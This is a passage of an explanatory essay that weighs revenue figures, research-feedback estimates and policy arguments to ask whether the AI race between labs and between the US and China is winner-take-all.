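Anthropic's figures come from the filing for its stock market listing, as summarised in Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*. OpenAI hasn't published comparable accounts. Its 2026 figures are press estimates quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*, and its 2025 figure is from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*. The comparison somewhat favours Anthropic, which counts the full value of some sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

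OpenAI lost its lead, yet its revenue was 75 percent higher in the third quarter than in the first. In the third quarter, the second-place company's revenue was 59 percent of the leader's. That is far from a winner-take-all payoff, though these figures measure sales, not profit, and both companies spend heavily. Anthropic alone had promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Only about half of that is due by the end of 2030, so the company is at least planning for a long contest.

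The reversal also doesn't fit the snowball example, in which the firm that starts ahead takes nearly the whole market. OpenAI fell behind when coding replaced chatbots as the main source of business. A new kind of product can change which firm leads, and OpenAI has been recovering by the same route. It told investors that its sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter, helped by discounts that undercut Anthropic. By late November, *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) put annualised revenue at $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI reportedly gave investors a figure of $50 billion in October, so the gap is uncertain.

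Stock market values are weaker evidence than sales. Investors have valued each company at more than a trillion dollars, but they would pay much the same price whether they expected the two companies to split an enormous market or thought each had an even chance of winning all of it.

### Is AI research feeding on itself?

The case for a payoff closer to winner-take-all starts with the labs' reports that AI is doing more of their research. Anthropic has said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February 2026, though its own models made the ratings (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, September 2026). OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that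 AI could eventually design its own successor without human help, but that "we are not there yet" and this outcome isn't inevitable.

These numbers show that labs use AI a great deal, but not whether each improvement is large enough to produce the next one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong that feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

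Their estimate has three steps, with progress measured on Epoch's index:

1. If a new model is one point better, it raises the lab's research effort by some percentage, which nobody has measured well.
2. In the past, research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so 1 percent more effort should eventually bring about 1 percent more efficiency.
3. Each 1 percent of efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.

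If a one-point improvement raises research effort by 15 percent, the extra efficiency is worth 15 × 0.065, or about one point. Each point then produces about one more, and progress sustains itself. If the increase in effort is below 15 percent, the effect fades.

To estimate the actual percentage, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Claude models 16 points apart. When the older one came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly found any benefit to engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. The engineers probably overestimated, and engineering is only part of research. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would be only about 4 percent per point.

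The 9 percent is an average, though, and the recent figure could be higher. If AI made engineers only 1.2 times as productive over the first eight points, the rest of the fourfold gain would have come over the last eight, at 16 percent a point, which is just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. In a note for METR, two of them write that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

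There are also reasons to expect the feedback to weaken. More AI researchers may need more computing power for experiments, and economists' attempts to measure how well one can replace the other have been inconclusive. Americans have been blocking data centres, with at least 20 projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. AI agents may also run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggest that agents do best where they can test ideas cheaply, such as finding better ways to prompt a model. They expect agents to do worse at improving pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, because testing whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive.

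Forecasters also disagree. In a 2025 survey, experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) estimated the chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different events, and a lab could reach Clark's milestone without a lasting acceleration.

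### Why past turnover can't rule out a threshold

Feedback below the threshold still amplifies progress. If a lab makes a one-point improvement, and each point leads to a further fraction *f* of a point, the total gain is 1 + *f* + *f*² + … = 1 / (1 − *f*). At 9 percent a point, *f* is about 0.6 and the total gain is about 2.4 points.

Now suppose one lab uses AI in its research slightly better than another. (The values of *f* are invented.)

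| | Weaker lab | Stronger lab | Ratio of total gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak feedback | *f* = 0.50, total 2.0 | *f* = 0.55, total 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Strong feedback | *f* = 0.90, total 10 | *f* = 0.95, total 20 | 2 |

The labs differ by the same amount in both rows, but the stronger lab's advantage grows from a tenth to double. Above the threshold, the sum has no limit. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in skill between companies could lead to large differences in power. Rivals took turns in the lead in 2024 and 2025, but the feedback was probably weak then, so we can't infer from that period how long a lead would last if the feedback became strong.

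A short lead could also matter more if AI sped up research. At today's pace, a lab seven weeks ahead is about 2 points ahead. Suppose it became the first to automate its research and progressed ten times faster for those seven weeks, while its rival continued as before. Its lead would grow by 17 points, more than the 15 points the top score gained in the year to June 2026.

The record of turnover is still relevant, because labs only weeks apart may cross a threshold at almost the same time. The tenfold example produces a winner only if the second lab is slow to automate its own research.

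Epoch's index covers only models that outsiders can test, so a lab could have a long lead that the index doesn't show. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects the top spot to keep changing every few weeks but notes that labs hold back stronger models for their own research. Public scores may be close partly because of when labs choose to release their models.

### Does the race have a finish line?

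The US government has described the AI competition as a race that somebody will win, and the White House called its July 2025 AI action plan *Winning the Race*. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* criticises the plan for treating innovation as winner-takes-all. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the American strategy rests on the belief that whoever finishes first gains a permanent advantage, and disputes that belief.

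Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official now at Stanford, argues in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (January 2026) that the United States and China are competing in several areas at once, not racing to a single finish line. These areas include the best models, chips and data centres, the spread of each country's technology abroad, and AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one doesn't automatically bring a lead in the others. Kahl estimates that American firms control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 percent. But he thinks the best Chinese models are already nearly as good for routine work, and that China could spread cheaper technology around the world and put more of it into factories. He expects both countries to be AI powers, with different strengths.

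The writer Dan Wang, whose 2025 letter the Lowy Institute quotes, is not sceptical of AI itself but doubts the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. He writes that the contest has no "clear end point" and no medal for whoever comes first. In his view, the United States needs more electricity, a stronger manufacturing base, and companies and workers who know how to use AI. Without these, China may do better once computing power is no longer the main constraint. Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* contrasts AI, which has no clear goal, with the space race, which aimed to land people on the Moon.

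The best argument for the winner-take-all view comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote in 2025 that because AI can help to make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025). This argument doesn't need a finish line that anyone can see in advance, so the objection that nobody has defined one doesn't apply. It also challenges Kahl's treatment of the areas of competition as separate, because a country with far better AI might use it to design chips, robots and weapons, and so gain a lead in those areas too.

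Kahl's view would still hold if the acceleration were narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think feedback is most likely to speed up work that a computer can check quickly, such as software and mathematics, while progress in messier fields lags. A country could then be years ahead in software and still need rivals' factories. Amodei's argument fits the contest between countries better than the one between American labs. The average Chinese lag of seven months is more than four times the median lead of seven weeks at the top, so the leading country would have much longer alone past a threshold than the leading company would.

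The heads of the labs speak as though both payoff structures were real. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei wrote that self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed outside evaluators inside each lab, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026).

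Ten days later, both companies released stronger and cheaper models. The subtitle of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*, is "I thought we were supposed to be slowing down the frontier." The releases don't prove that the promises were insincere, since neither company had agreed to slow down alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a firm can sincerely prefer a joint slowdown and still race until it trusts its rival to join in. Outside evaluators could help build that trust.

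In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another way to make progress visible. He published curves from OpenAI's internal training and asked companies to adopt a common measure of how well a model predicts text, so that they could set a safe pace before reaching critical abilities, according to the Arabic news site Elbadil (*حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل*, 2026). A shared measure would help firms check each other only if they all reported it honestly.

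### What would tell the two apart

Several observations would point one way or the other:

| What to watch | Continuing competition | A sharper prize ahead | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's time at the top | Months | A year or more, with a growing margin | At most 216 days since February 2024 |
| Lag of the best open-weight models | Steady or shrinking | Growing | About 7 months in June 2026 |
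| Extra research effort per index point | Below 15% | Above 15% and rising | About 9%, probably an overestimate |
| The strongest models | On sale soon after training | Kept for the lab's own research | Mostly unknown |
| Income of the second company | Grows with the market | Shrinks as one firm takes the profits | 59% of the leader's revenue |

Some of these signs are ambiguous. A lab may withhold a model because it is dangerous, as OpenAI said of GPT-6.1 Astra, because it costs too much to run, or because it is more valuable in the lab than on the market. Only the last reason suggests that the lab expects a lead to compound. Moving computing power from paying customers to research would be stronger evidence, since the lab would be giving up income now for a better position later. OpenAI's 100-fold increase doesn't show this, because it is a change within the research budget.

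If feedback grew strong enough, research effort would rise first, then the gap between internal and public models, and only later public scores and revenue. Two companies could therefore both keep reporting healthy sales while one privately pulled ahead, and a long run at the top of a public index might come too late to be a useful warning.

The earliest signs are the hardest for outsiders to see. Cunningham and colleagues list the data that labs could safely publish, including the share of their research budgets spent on running AI models. They found no public data on that share.
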